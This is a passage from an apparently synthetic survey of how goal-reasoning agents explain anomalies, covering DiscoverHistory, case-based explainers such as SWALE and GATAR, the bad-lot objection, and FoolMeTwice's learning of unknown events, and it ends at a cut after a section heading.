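The first three terms measure plausibility, and the other two are meant to speed up the search. Molineaux and Aha justify the age term by arguing that the agent would probably have noticed an older mistake already. That is true of a soldier in plain view, but not of a pit that nobody has driven over. After 150 observations, assuming that a pit had been there from the start would add about 150 to the cost, as much as 15 separate assumptions. The same assumption would have added far less near the beginning of the mission.

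Molineaux and Aha chose weights of 10 and 6 because these gave age, assumption cost and event load similar ranges in the patrol simulation. The weights are not derived from probabilities, so a soldier's routine walk and an act of sabotage would each count as one action with a weight of 10. Molineaux and Aha acknowledge that the effect of the weights in other domains needs more study.

### A soldier leaves the starting point

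Their worked example begins early in a patrol. The robot is following the team leader, member1, and expects another soldier, member2, to be at the starting location. The fourth observation contradicts this in two ways. It places member2 at an unnamed location and on a path called route1, whereas the third placed member2 at the starting location and on no route.

Only one repair can account for the new location report. The robot must have received an update from member2's GPS transponder between the third and fourth observations. DiscoverHistory adds this event but leaves the reported route open as ?route56. The update creates four new inconsistencies:

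- Member2 must be following ?route56, but by default a soldier is on no route.
- The value of ?route56 must be a route, but it has no value yet.
- Member2 must be away from the start, but the first observation placed member2 there.
- The update reports ?route56, but the fourth observation reports route1.

DiscoverHistory next generates three candidate repairs. Molineaux and Aha write that the location clash is being repaired, but the candidates they list repair the first inconsistency, about the route.

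| Candidate | Age | Precedence ambiguity | Assumptions | Depth | Event load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member2 moved along some route | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Member2 was already on some route at the start | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| Member2 is on no route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The move has a precedence ambiguity of 2 because it could have happened before or after the second observation, and before or after the third. The second candidate has an age penalty of 3 because it changes a fact that was true three observations ago.

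The third candidate has the lowest cost because it makes no assumption, but it is not a complete explanation. In the domain model, a GPS update passes on the soldier's actual route, so if member2 is on no route, the update should show none. The fourth observation shows route1. The candidate also includes nothing that moves member2 away from the start. Its cost of 8 covers only the repairs made so far. Assuming that member2 moved would add at least 11, for the assumption and the extra search step, and would not resolve the contradiction over the route.

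After more search, the algorithm finds that member2 left the start along route1 between the third and fourth observations. This explanation has a cost of 20: 10 for the assumed move, 4 for depth and 6 for the GPS event. Event projection then adds two events in which the other patrol members see what member2 is doing. These add only one step of depth, which brings the final cost to 21.

Two variables are still open. One is member2's destination, which later observations may reveal. The other is an identifier for member2's activity, which never appears in an observation, so it will stay open without affecting what the robot understands. The history also does not include a reason for the move. Molineaux and Aha leave that to plan recognition software, which can look for plans that contain the inferred actions.

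### Testing the method against a forward search

DHAgent has to repeat this process throughout a mission. After each observation, it checks whether any of its explanations is still ambiguously plausible and starts a new search only if none is.

Molineaux and Aha compared the method with a forward search they built as a baseline. After each observation, the baseline extends every explanation it holds with each action the soldiers could have performed, projects the consequences, and discards the results that contradict the observation. Because the remaining explanations could fill the computer's memory, it keeps a random selection of at most 10 or 30. If no explanation survives, it stops searching and continues to report the last set it found.

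Each condition had 10 runs, all with the same starting state but different random choices by the three soldiers. A typical state contained about 400 facts. By the end of a run, DiscoverHistory's explanation usually included more than 100 actions and 400 events.

| Method | Time per observation | Total time explaining |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoverHistory | 2.2 seconds | 5.4 minutes |
| Forward search keeping 10 explanations | 45.2 seconds | 94.0 minutes |
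| Forward search keeping 30 explanations | 176.1 seconds | 425.6 minutes |

New observations arrived every 45.5 seconds of simulated time on average, so DiscoverHistory left the robot more than 40 seconds to plan and act. The smaller baseline used almost the whole interval, even though explanation ended early in some of its runs. The larger one would have fallen further behind with every observation. The differences in time were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

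Molineaux and Aha measured accuracy by comparing each explanation with a record of what happened. Precision is the share of inferred actions and events that were real, and recall is the share of real ones that the agent inferred. An inferred occurrence with open variables could receive partial credit.

DiscoverHistory was about as accurate as the baseline with 30 explanations, and had a small lead later in the run. Their 95% confidence intervals no longer overlapped after 36 observations for precision and after 63 for recall. The baseline with 10 explanations became less accurate over time because in some runs it lost every plausible explanation and kept repeating an old one.

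No method achieved a recall far above 0.8, because some actions and events took place away from the robot, where it could not observe their effects. It might have inferred a few of them from later observations, but Molineaux and Aha consider near-perfect recall highly unrealistic. A better search would therefore do little to raise recall.

The scoring favored the baseline because, when an agent held several explanations, Molineaux and Aha scored the most accurate one, which a real agent could not identify. But the baseline was also weakened by choosing at random which explanations to keep. A forward search that ranked them might have done better with the same memory.

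Molineaux and Aha attribute DiscoverHistory's speed to its backward search. A forward search has more branches as the number of possible actions grows, while a backward search does more work at each step but considers only actions that could remove an inconsistency. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it separately, because DiscoverHistory also had open variables, a cost function and a policy for ordering repairs, which the baseline lacked. All the runs used the one domain for which the researchers had chosen the weights.

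### Differences between explanations that do not matter

The patrol experiment measured how closely an explanation matched the true history, but an agent may not need such a close match. Task, Wilson and colleagues (2018) studied this question in *Investigating the Solution Space for Online Iterative Explanation in Goal Reasoning Agents*. They define the online iterative explanation problem as maintaining a complete, plausible history that is consistent with all observations so far, and updating it after each new one. Earlier work had proposed methods for doing this, whereas they analyse the solution space, the set of all consistent explanations at a given moment.

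*Special issue on goal reasoning* (2018) summarises the main result of a paper that distinguishes between important and unimportant uncertainty about the true history and state. The paper proves that an agent does not need to know the true explanation, but that narrowing down the possible explanations can guide it towards more reasonable actions.

Suppose that, in a deterministic world, a rover's motor failed on either Monday or Tuesday, and everything else about the rover's present state is the same in both cases. The agent would predict the same outcome for any plan under either history, so choosing between them doesn't help it plan. Choosing between a pit and a motor fault does, because digging works in only one of those cases.

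The same gap in knowledge can become important later. While the robot in the patrol is following member1, it does not need to know where member2 is going. If it receives an order to bring member2 some equipment, it needs a value for ?dest57, the open variable for member2's destination. A program that had permanently discarded all unimportant uncertainty would then have to recover it.

Grouping explanations by their consequences can also change which one looks best. Suppose a rover assigns a probability of 0.4 to a pit, 0.3 to a fault in its left motor, and 0.3 to a fault in its right motor. The pit is the most probable single explanation, but the probability of a motor fault is 0.6. If both faults call for the same repair, an agent that adopts the most probable single explanation will respond to a pit when it more likely needs the repair.

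DiscoverHistory's variables capture only part of this. A variable can stand for the unknown destination of a move, but the domain model represents a pit and a motor fault as separate facts, so they belong to separate explanations. The 2015 search returns only one of those explanations. The agent can tell which details of it are unresolved, but has no record of an important rival.

Task and colleagues map the solution space first rigorously, in the situation calculus, and then with a more intuitive framework based on sets of states. Their contribution is theoretical and meant to help later algorithms become more efficient and less risky. They do not propose a new algorithm.

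### Dividing a growing history into narratives

An agent that keeps a complete history has more to search through with every observation. The times in the patrol experiment imply that a run had about 150 observations and lasted a little under two hours of simulated time. At the same rate, an explanation covering two weeks would contain roughly 90,000 actions and events. Molineaux and Aha report only the average time per observation, so it is unclear whether the search slowed as the history grew.

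A long-lived agent accumulates so much experience that reasoning over all of it becomes inefficient or impossible. Anderson, Vattam and Aha call this the bounding problem in *NI-DiscoverHistory* (2014). One known solution is to let the agent forget. Some programs that remember past episodes delete memories as they age, and one model deletes them according to their emotional weight.

Anderson and colleagues propose to organise the history instead. They draw on research suggesting that people divide their experience into meaningful stories. In their design, a narrative is an explanation that covers one stretch of the agent's history, and a meta-narrative is a structure that groups narratives together. They define it as a tuple ⟨{*N*}, *R*, *O*⟩:

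- {*N*} is a set of narratives, or a set of smaller meta-narratives.
- *R* is a rule for deciding which narratives belong to the set. It can change over time and need not be deterministic.
- *O* is a partial order on the members of the set.

In their example, a small team goes on a scouting mission. The narratives are the possible plans of the infantry, scouts, communications officers and robots. *R* requires these roles to be present and includes general rules, such as reporting unexpected activity. *O* specifies that the team reaches a checkpoint, then reports success, then awaits orders. The agent would reason over a few narratives instead of every recorded event. It could also use information that raw observations lack, such as each narrative's goals.

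The analysis by Task and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work. If only the present state matters for planning, the agent can carry forward the facts that still hold and leave most of the old detail alone. A rover that found a pit on its first trip needs to remember where the pit is, but usually not the history that led it to that conclusion.

However, old observations also help rule out explanations. For example, an earlier safe crossing of L0 can rule out a pit there. If the crossing belongs to the narrative of the first trip and the agent searches only the narrative of the third, the pit becomes a possible explanation again, unless the agent carried the crossing forward as a fact. To avoid this, the agent would have to know in advance which facts a later search might need, or be able to reopen an earlier narrative.

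Anderson and colleagues planned an evaluation but reported no results. They would first run the existing system for longer and longer lifetimes to measure how its performance declined. They would then check that dividing the history did no harm over an ordinary lifetime, and finally compare the two systems as the lifetime increased.

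## Explanations adapted from past cases

In case-based explanation, an agent stores its explanations, retrieves one from a similar situation, and adapts it to the new facts. The agent can then avoid some of the work that the DiscoverHistory algorithm repeats because it does not store explanations for reuse. If a rover drives into a second pit, DiscoverHistory works through the same kinds of repair that it tried for the first.

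In the 1980s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale developed the method of adapting past explanations, using programs that read news stories. Like autonomous agents, these programs had to notice events that contradicted their expectations and find the causes. Researchers later used the same kind of stored explanation in agents that clear simulated mines.

### Explanation patterns

An explanation pattern, or XP, is a reusable causal structure that links observed facts to the fact that needs explaining. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, call these patterns "fossilized explanations". One of their examples, "killed for the insurance money", explains an untimely death: a beneficiary who dislikes the policyholder and wants money commits murder to inherit a large sum. The pattern also lists past deaths it has explained and signs that it may apply,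 such as heavy insurance and a suspicious beneficiary.

Ram (1993), in *AQUA*, divides a pattern into parts that a program can match against a situation. A pattern for a stuck rover might look like this:

| Part | Role | Stuck rover |
|---|---|---|
| Explains node | the fact to explain | the rover did not move |
| Pre-XP nodes | everything the agent must already know for the pattern to apply, including the explains node | the rover received an order to drive |
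| XP-asserted nodes | the premises that the pattern adds | there is a pit under the rover |
| Internal nodes and links | the causal steps in between | the wheels sink and lose their grip |

A model-based program would assemble this chain from separate rules, whereas a case-based program retrieves it whole and can replace a link that does not fit while keeping the rest.

### How SWALE explains a racehorse's death

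Schank's group named its program SWALE after a racehorse that died a week after winning the Belmont Stakes. Newspapers had reported few facts about the death, and most people knew little about racehorses, but they still came up with hypotheses, which Leake and Owens collected. One person thought of Jim Fixx, a well-known runner with a hereditary heart defect who died when jogging overtaxed his heart. Racehorses don't jog for recreation, but replacing jogging with racing gives a plausible explanation of Swale's death.

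Leake (1995), in *Abduction, Experience, and Goals*, describes how the program does something similar with the death of the singer Janis Joplin:

1. **Classify the anomaly.** A star racehorse in peak form has died prematurely.
2. **Retrieve an explanation.** The stress of stardom and easy access to drugs led Joplin to use drugs recreationally, and she died of an accidental overdose.
3. **Test it.** Recreational drug use does not fit a horse.
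4. **Adapt it.** The program drops the parts that don't apply and keeps the overdose. Nothing now accounts for the overdose, so the program looks for a reason why a racehorse would have received drugs. Its stored knowledge includes the fact that people sometimes give racehorses performance-enhancing drugs.
5. **Test the result.** The new hypothesis is that Swale died of an accidental overdose of performance-enhancing drugs. The program checks whether this is plausible and provides the information it needs, and can adapt it again if not.

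SWALE keeps the Joplin explanation specific and generalises it only as far as each new problem requires. A program that had immediately turned it into a general rule, such as "stress and access to drugs can lead to a fatal overdose", could not have applied that rule to Swale. Leake also considers early generalisation risky when an explanation leaves something out. An explanation for a car's breakdown may hold only for cars with a certain engine layout, even if nobody recorded that condition. Reusing it for a very similar car is safer than applying it to all cars.

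### Leake's comparison with model-based abduction

Leake compares this approach with programs that build explanations by working backwards through rules, and identifies six differences:

| Issue | Typical model-based program | Case-based program |
|---|---|---|
| What an explanation is | a proof that depends on some assumptions | a plausible chain that supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it |
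| When to explain | when given a query, or for every input | when an anomaly occurs |
| What to explain | why the event happened | why it happened and why the program expected something else |
| How to find candidates | build each one from rules | retrieve and adapt earlier explanations |
| What makes one best | plausibility, often measured by simplicity | similarity to past explanations, plausibility and usefulness |
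| When to evaluate | after generating the candidates | during generation, to guide the next change |

The later system DiscoverHistory fits only partly into the model-based category because it shares some features with case-based programs. It starts from an anomaly, can withdraw the assumption that led to the wrong prediction, and uses each inconsistency it finds to determine which repairs to try next. It differs from case-based programs in where its candidate explanations come from and how it evaluates them.

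Retrieving past explanations can greatly reduce search if the program files them well. ACCEPTER, a successor to SWALE, files them first by type of anomaly and then by details such as the people or events involved. If a bank robbery succeeds despite tight security, ACCEPTER looks for explanations of other bank robberies that got past security. If it finds none, it looks for explanations of other crimes that succeeded despite precautions. The explanations it retrieves are therefore likely to address why the robbery was surprising.

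Leake's argument about usefulness applies even when every candidate explanation is true. Suppose John breaks into a cash machine because he needs money to repay a loan shark, and succeeds because the bank has removed its security camera for repair. A childhood friend who never expected John to steal needs to know about the debt, while a bank officer who thought the machine was secure needs to know about the camera. Comparing the explanations' probabilities would not help either person. ACCEPTER has separate criteria for six uses of an explanation, including predicting an event, preventing it and making a repair.

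Leake also points out that ranking candidates, for example by their number of assumptions, does not show that the best one is good enough, because the true explanation may not be among them. Case-based programs have the same problem, since they consider only explanations they can retrieve and adapt. ACCEPTER therefore compares each assumption and causal step with stereotypes of what normally happens, but does not work out how the assumptions interact. Leake acknowledges that ACCEPTER also ignores how close the two best candidates are, although a near-tie can be a good reason to wait.

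Leake supports the approach with worked examples but does not compare its accuracy with that of a model-based program. The article cites psychological experiments in which people favoured explanations based on earlier, similar episodes. These experiments are evidence about how people reason, but they do not show that such explanations are more often true. The two approaches can be combined, because a model-based program can supply the explanations that a case-based one stores.

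### Patterns for an underwater mine-clearing vehicle

In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues adapted Meta-AQUA, an extension of Ram's story-reading program AQUA, for an agent that controls a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle has to clear mines from two areas of a shipping lane before ships pass through. A mine anywhere else is an anomaly. Meta-AQUA receives the vehicle's actions and observations as a sequence of events, like a story.

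In one pattern, the explains node is "the vehicle detects a mine", and a pre-XP node gives the vehicle's location. If both match the observations, Meta-AQUA uses their details to fill in the rest of the pattern, giving the explanation that an enemy submarine laid mines at that location. The agent then works back through the causes until it reaches one it can act on, and adopts the goal of apprehending the enemy vessel. This adaptation is simpler than SWALE's because the program fills in variables but does not replace one cause with another.

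Kondrakunta and colleagues wrote the patterns by hand and assumed that exactly one would match any anomaly that needed a response. Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues (2020), in *Case-Based Explanations and Goal Specific Resource Estimations*, describe an agent called GATAR that can choose among several. They list seven patterns:

| Supposed cause | Anomaly it can explain | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
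| A fishing vessel laid a mine | one mine in a supposedly clear area | apprehend the vessel, clear the area or reroute ships |
| The vehicle's sensor failed | one mine in a clear area, or none where the agent expected them | recalibrate or replace the sensor, or use another vehicle |
| Tides moved the mines | one or more mines in a clear area, or none where the agent expected them | clear the area |
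| An earlier survey missed the mines | several mines in a clear area | report the earlier vehicle, clear all such areas or reroute ships |
| An enemy ship laid mines in a circle | several mines in a clear area | apprehend the ship, clear the area or reroute ships |
| An aircraft laid mines in a line | several mines in a clear area | report the aircraft, clear the area or reroute ships |
| The vehicle mistook a harmless object for a mine | one or more apparent mines | recalibrate or replace the sensor, or use another vehicle |

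A single mine in a clear area fits four of these patterns, and several mines fit five. The choice of pattern matters because a sensor fault requires a repair, while a line of mines requires a search along the line.

### Selecting a pattern by probability

GATAR chooses among the matching patterns by Bayesian inference, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. For a pattern *X* and a piece of evidence *e*, the rule is:

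P(*X* | *e*) = P(*e* | *X*) × P(*X*) / P(*e*)

The prior, P(*X*), is the probability of the pattern before the agent considers the evidence, and P(*e* | *X*) is the probability of the evidence if the pattern is correct. The evidence comes from the pattern's premises, such as "the mines form a line". Experts provide the priors before the mission. If the agent has no evidence yet, it selects the pattern with the highest prior.

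The agent also adds the selected pattern's premises to its expectations, so that later observations can reveal a mistake. In one example, the vehicle finds a mine on its way to the shipping lane. The probabilities are 0.5 for a fishing vessel, 0.14 for a sensor fault and 0.08 for tides. The agent selects the fishing vessel explanation, adopts the goal of reporting the vessel, and expects no more mines in that area. When it finds another, it drops that goal and switches to the aircraft pattern, which predicts a line of mines.

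The GATAR team tested this method against an agent that retrieved the same candidates but chose one at random. The library contained ten patterns. Nine ships tried to cross in three groups, and the researchers counted how many survived. They varied how long the first group waited after the vehicle began its mission, and ran each agent five times at each delay.

In one scenario, an aircraft had laid all the mines in lines. GATAR saved more ships than the random agent at every delay longer than 0.25 minutes, and all nine survived with a delay of 1.25 minutes. The random agent had not cleared all the mines even with a delay of 2.5 minutes.

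In the other scenario, an enemy ship had laid a circle of mines between the two target areas, and an aircraft had laid the rest. GATAR's earlier evidence pointed to an aircraft, so it began by searching for another line. When the mines did not form one, it switched to a more thorough search. It did better than the random agent at delays longer than 0.75 minutes, and all nine ships again survived when the delay was 1.25 minutes. With a delay of 0.25 minutes, all the ships sank with GATAR, while in two of the five runs the random agent happened to clear a mine that would have sunk a ship.

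These results show that choosing a pattern carefully can be much better than choosing at random. They do not show how much the Bayesian update contributed, because the researchers tested neither an agent that always used the highest-prior pattern nor one that searched the whole lane regardless of the cause. The simulated mines also formed regular patterns that matched the stored cases, and the researchers acknowledge that real observations would be noisier.

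Even with a good explanation, an agent can have more goals than it has time to pursue. Gogineni and colleagues had GATAR select the goal with the highest priority and break ties by choosing the one that needed the fewest resources. They compared it with an agent that picked goals at random and one that formulated no new goals, in ten scenarios with ten ships each. With no head start, about 17% of the ships got through whichever agent controlled the vehicle. With longer head starts, GATAR did best. The random agent did worse when the head start increased from 150 to 200 seconds, because it spent time pursuing the enemy instead of clearing mines.

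### A familiar pattern for an unfamiliar cause

Ram's AQUA illustrates how retrieval can go wrong. One of its stories, based on a 1985 newspaper report, is about a 16-year-old Lebanese boy recruited for a suicide car bombing. AQUA looks for patterns under the type of action and the stereotypes that the boy fits. It finds none for a teenager, but under the stereotype of a Lebanese person it finds one in which the bomber is a religious fanatic. It then turns the pattern's premises into questions about the boy's religion and zeal. The recruiters had actually blackmailed the boy, and AQUA rejects the hypothesis when the story later reveals that he is a Shiite Muslim but not a fanatic.

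AQUA corrected its mistake because the story contained the answer to its question. A rover might have to run a test to get a similar answer, and some premises may be impossible to check. AQUA can also miss the right explanation after verifying every premise of a hypothesis, because it then accepts that hypothesis and rejects the alternatives. If the boy had been both zealous and a victim of blackmail, it could have accepted zeal, the familiar explanation, and missed the blackmail that was his real reason. GATAR has a related weakness, since it selects a single explanation even if a ship and an aircraft have both mined the same area.

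Ram distinguishes three reasons why a pattern-based program may fail to predict an event. It may have no suitable pattern, its pattern may be wrong or incomplete, or it may have the right pattern but not retrieve it because the pattern is indexed under other situations. For example, a program may have patterns for both blackmail and suicide bombings but no link between them. AQUA can add such a link after a story supplies the answer, but this only helps with later stories. Wrong patterns are harder to correct if they seem to work. Schank and Leake warn that people rely on some patterns that are irrational or false, and a program that favours explanations similar to past ones could repeat an old mistake.

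Missing patterns are a risk especially for agents with small libraries. AQUA had about 20 abstract patterns and 10 specific ones, and Ram notes that this limited the range of stories it could handle. When Kondrakunta and colleagues' agent finds no matching pattern, it decides the anomaly needs no response and continues with its plan. This works for a mine outside the shipping lane, which the patterns deliberately exclude. But the agent would also ignore a serious danger if no expert had written a pattern for it.

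## When no known event explains the anomaly

A search through a domain model has much the same limit as a search through stored patterns. DiscoverHistory builds every history from events and facts that experts wrote into the model. If the model lacks the true cause, the search will find either a false explanation or none. Finding none can be more useful to an agent than finding a false one, because it suggests that something is missing from the model.

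### The best of a bad lot

Textbooks often describe abduction as a simple rule: compare the candidate explanations for the evidence, and infer that the best one is true. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this may yield only "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The premise of the rule is comparative. It ranks a hypothesis only against the other candidates.
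2. The conclusion is absolute. It states that the hypothesis is true.
3. The rule is therefore reliable only if the candidates usually include the best of all possible explanations, even those that nobody has thought of.
4. People can hardly ever consider every possible explanation, and there is little reason to think they have a special talent for hitting on the best one.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, then finds that some cheese has disappeared, but considers only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very unlikely, and the person never considered that the cause might be a mouse.

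An agent can complete its list of candidate explanations by adding the hypothesis that all the others are false. The list must then contain a true hypothesis, but the new one yields no definite predictions, so it is hard to rank against the others. If a rover adds "neither a pit nor a motor fault" to its list, that hypothesis doesn't help it decide whether to dig.

Peter Lipton defended the original rule by arguing that scientists can rank theories reliably only if their background theories are roughly true. They arrived at those theories by the same process of proposing and ranking, so they must be fairly good at proposing true ones. Dellsén replies that "reliably" is ambiguous. Scientists can rank theories by how well the evidence supports them even if their background theories are false, but they cannot always rank them by how close they are to the truth, because evidence can be misleading.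 Until the 1950s or 1960s, for example, the evidence favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift.

Lipton's argument would help an agent even less. The agent's background knowledge is its domain model, which its designers wrote. If the model describes pits correctly, that is evidence that the designers understood pits, but not that the agent can think of causes they left out.

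A more promising reply is to change the rule. Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right, although philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers instead proposed inferring only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. This avoids the objection, but a rover cannot plan from the conclusion that a pit is closer to the truth than a motor fault.

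In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) describes someone who finds a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames one roommate without thinking of the other. Davey would allow this inference only if the person had good reason to believe it was the best of all the easily available explanations, including any that a little calm thought would produce. This requirement delays the inference until people know the subject fairly well, but a stuck rover may have to act sooner. The software equivalent of calm thought is a longer search of the domain model, which cannot find a cause that the model lacks.

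DiscoverHistory already has a version of the "good enough" requirement, because it rejects any history that contradicts an observation, even if every alternative is worse. An agent can therefore detect a bad lot only when all its candidates conflict with what it observed. Suppose a rover's wheel jams against a rock, but its domain model includes pits and not rocks. A pit would account for the failed drive, so the search succeeds and the rover has no sign that its model is incomplete.

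### Locating an unknown event

Molineaux and Aha designed FoolMeTwice, an agent that learns from explanation failures. It extends ARTUE, which uses DiscoverHistory to explain anomalies. When FoolMeTwice cannot find a consistent explanation, it infers that an event outside its domain model has occurred.

The agent then has to work out when the event happened. The time of the anomaly is a poor guide, because the agent may not observe the event or its effects until later. Molineaux and Aha therefore let DiscoverHistory set an inconsistency aside by adding an inconsistency patch, an artificial event placed between the two clashing occurrences. Its only precondition is that the disputed fact *p* is false, and its only effect is to make *p* true, so it cannot create another inconsistency. The history still counts as inconsistent, because the patch shows where an explanation is missing but does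 not supply one.

Each change to a history has a cost, and a lower total means a more plausible history:

| Change | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refinement, such as adding a known event | 1 | known events are more plausible than unknown ones |
| Abandoning an event that the agent learned earlier | 5 | the agent should not give up learned events too readily, but should do so before inventing another event to cancel their effects |
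| Inconsistency patch | 10 | the agent should blame an unknown event only as a last resort |

The agent adopts the history with the lowest total cost, which Molineaux and Aha call the minimally inconsistent explanation. It uses the patches in this history to estimate when the unknown events occurred and what they changed.

For example, suppose a rover's camera and arm both stop working overnight. The domain model contains events in which a loss of power shuts down each device, but no event that could cut the power. The rover used its arm the evening before, so it must have had power then. One history has a separate patch for each device and a total penalty of 20. Another has a single patch for the loss of power, followed by the two known shutdowns, and a total penalty of 12. The agent adopts the history with the lower penalty, which places one unknown event between the arm's last use and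 the two shutdowns.

A patch resembles the hypothesis that all the known candidates are false, since both explain the anomaly by something outside the model. But a patch also has a definite effect and a limited range of possible times, so the agent can look for whatever triggered it.

The costs are fixed judgements of plausibility and do not come from data. If the agent compares histories by cost alone, it will choose a history with one unknown event over a true history that needs eleven ordinary refinements.

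### Learning what triggers the event

FoolMeTwice next looks for conditions that could have triggered the event, using a modified version of FOIL, a program that learns logical rules from examples. For each patch, it collects all the states in which the event could have started, at least one of which must have triggered it. The agent treats the remaining states in its histories as cases where the event did not occur. It then searches for conditions that hold in at least one state from each collection and in none of the remaining states, using several rules if necessary. Molineaux and Aha illustrate this with *The Princess Bride*, a novel in which the characters enter a swamp with unfamiliar dangers. From states in which Buttercup began to sink, the program could learn that she sinks when she is at a sandy location and is not already sinking.

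The agent adds the learned event to its domain model, where both the planner and DiscoverHistory can use it. If the same effect needs a patch in a later scenario, the agent discards every event it has learned for that effect and learns new ones from all the examples so far. It also relearns the causes of an effect after abandoning one of its learned events.

This method can add new events to the model, but not new kinds of fact. The program builds its conditions from facts the model can already represent, so it could not learn that sand causes sinking if the model could not represent sand. The agent also cannot learn numerical conditions or continuous processes, such as a battery that drains faster as the temperature falls.

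### The Satellites and MudWorld tests

Molineaux and Aha tested FoolMeTwice in two simulated worlds, each with one event missing from the agent's domain model.

In Satellites, three satellites shared 12 instruments and had to take five images. The missing event was the lens breaking when a satellite photographed an object that was too bright. A repair took 10 units of time, while turning a satellite took one. The agent could not directly observe that an object was too bright, but such objects caused a visible lens flare during calibration.

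In MudWorld, a robot had to cross a six-by-six grid in which each location had a 40% chance of being muddy. The missing event was the robot slowing to half speed in mud. The robot could not observe mud directly, but it received a signal whenever it entered a location next to a muddy one.

The researchers generated 50 training scenarios and 25 test scenarios for each world. In each of 10 replications, they measured how long the agent took to complete the test scenarios before and after it trained on five scenarios. They compared the agent with a version that did not learn and a version that had a complete model from the start, whose performance they treated as optimal.

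In both worlds, FoolMeTwice gained more than 90% relative to optimal performance within five training scenarios. This presumably means it closed more than 90% of the gap between its initial performance and that of the agent with the complete model. Its performance improved by a statistically significant amount after one training scenario (*p* < 0.05). Although its plans improved, the agent at first took longer to run in Satellites because some of the early learned events were inefficient to compute.

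These results are good evidence that an agent can repair a small gap in its model after very little experience. But the gaps suited the method, because only one event was missing from the agent's model of each world. That event was deterministic, and there was an observable clue to its hidden trigger. The tests measured how quickly the agent completed its tasks, not whether it had learned the right conditions, and Molineaux and Aha note that even an inaccurate model may improve an agent's plans. They did not test competing agents, and acknowledge that programs for learning the conditional effects of actions might also have done well.

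### False alarms and missed events

Molineaux and Aha acknowledge that FoolMeTwice may run out of time or reach its search limit before it finds an explanation that its model allows. It then infers an unknown event that never happened, and may learn a false rule from it. The agent may later abandon a learned event that makes wrong predictions. But like a wrongly assumed pit, a false event can persist if the planner avoids the places where it could be tested.

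The opposite error occurs when observations are ambiguous and the agent accepts a wrong explanation that fits them. For example, a rover may attribute a jammed wheel to a pit when the wheel is stuck against a rock. It then learns nothing about rocks, and any goal it bases on the explanation will address the wrong problem.

A deeper search is less likely to miss a valid explanation, but it may also find a false one that fits by coincidence, because it considers more complicated histories. Adding hidden facts and optional events to the model has a similar effect, because the agent can then find some explanation for more observations.

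Waiting for repeated failures is another way to reduce false alarms. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that resumes learning when its observations violate the same rule several times in a row, or when it keeps returning to a state where all its predictions fail. Designers choose the number of failures based on how sensitive they want the agent to be. Waiting makes sense when failures do little harm, but not when each one causes damage such as a broken lens.

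Repetition can also help an agent find the right condition. In an example from *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025), a closed door stops an agent from reaching a table. After the first failure, the agent changes its model so that it no longer expects to reach the table, but it may still expect to reach a chair or the kitchen. It must experience the situation again before it can identify an open door as the missing precondition.

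An agent can also look for gaps in its knowledge before they cause an anomaly. *Learning from Exploration*, a follow-up by Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues that involved both of FoolMeTwice's designers, describes an agent that favours actions it has rarely tried in situations like the current one. The agent was tested in simple rooms in the video game *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, where it had to learn when it could move in each of eight directions. After about 100 actions, every version, including one that chose its actions at random, had learned rules with a combined accuracy of at least 75%. The agent could observe the whole room, and nothing in it changed unless the agent moved. Exploration would be riskier for a rover that might drive into a pit.

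### Revising a model with new facts and processes

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a later system, can add new kinds of fact as well as new causes. It is designed for robots in worlds where changes continue without them, such as a jug filling under a running tap. The robot starts with a model of its own actions, a few basic facts it can recognise, and one or two demonstrations. In one illustration, its first plan spills the water, and it then revises its model and makes a plan that succeeds.

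To learn a process, the system divides its experience into segments, each ending when a fact changes. It groups the segments by which facts changed, and a language model proposes a few possible processes for each group. The system selects the process *L* that maximises P(*C* | *L*) × P(*L*), where *C* is the group of segments and P(*L*) favours processes with shorter descriptions. Each process has a strength and a range of possible delays, so its effect may be uncertain or arrive late, whereas FoolMeTwice's events always occur as soon as their conditions hold.

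The language model also proposes new kinds of fact, each written as a short program that checks the robot's observations. The system keeps those that help its learned model account for the data. Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tabletop environments. The learned models worked on new tasks with more objects and more complex goals, and outperformed several baselines. The system can still choose only among the processes and facts that the language model proposes, so the bad-lot objection applies here too.

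Language models are a promising source of candidate explanations because they draw on far more general knowledge than experts can write into a domain model. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, use a language model to propose missing facts and action effects, which the robot then tests. In one demonstration, a robot guessed that a microwave button added ten seconds, saw that it added only five, and corrected its model. In simulated tests, planners that could not expand their models failed consistently, and planners that treated the proposals as uncertain did best. The method assumes that the language model proposes a correct hypothesis within a limited number of attempts.

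Several changes to a model may fit the same observations, so an agent also has to decide whether to commit to one. Hwang and Won (2026) studied this choice in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, using 24 simulated two-stage devices. A hidden rule determined which settings each stage would accept. The controller started with a wrong rule, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed a correction that fitted a few observations. Often, many other corrections fitted them too. In one recorded case, 20 rules were possible for the first stage and nine for the second.

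The controller's costs fell by 2.14% when, instead of committing fully to the language model's correction, it gave that correction half its confidence and divided the rest equally among all the rules that fitted. When the controller could also learn from its ordinary work, treating all the rules as equally likely cost less than favouring the language model's choice. Most of the savings came from a subset of the devices. The experiment avoided the bad-lot problem because every true rule was simple enough to be among the candidates from the start.

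## How a mistaken explanation leads to a mistaken goal

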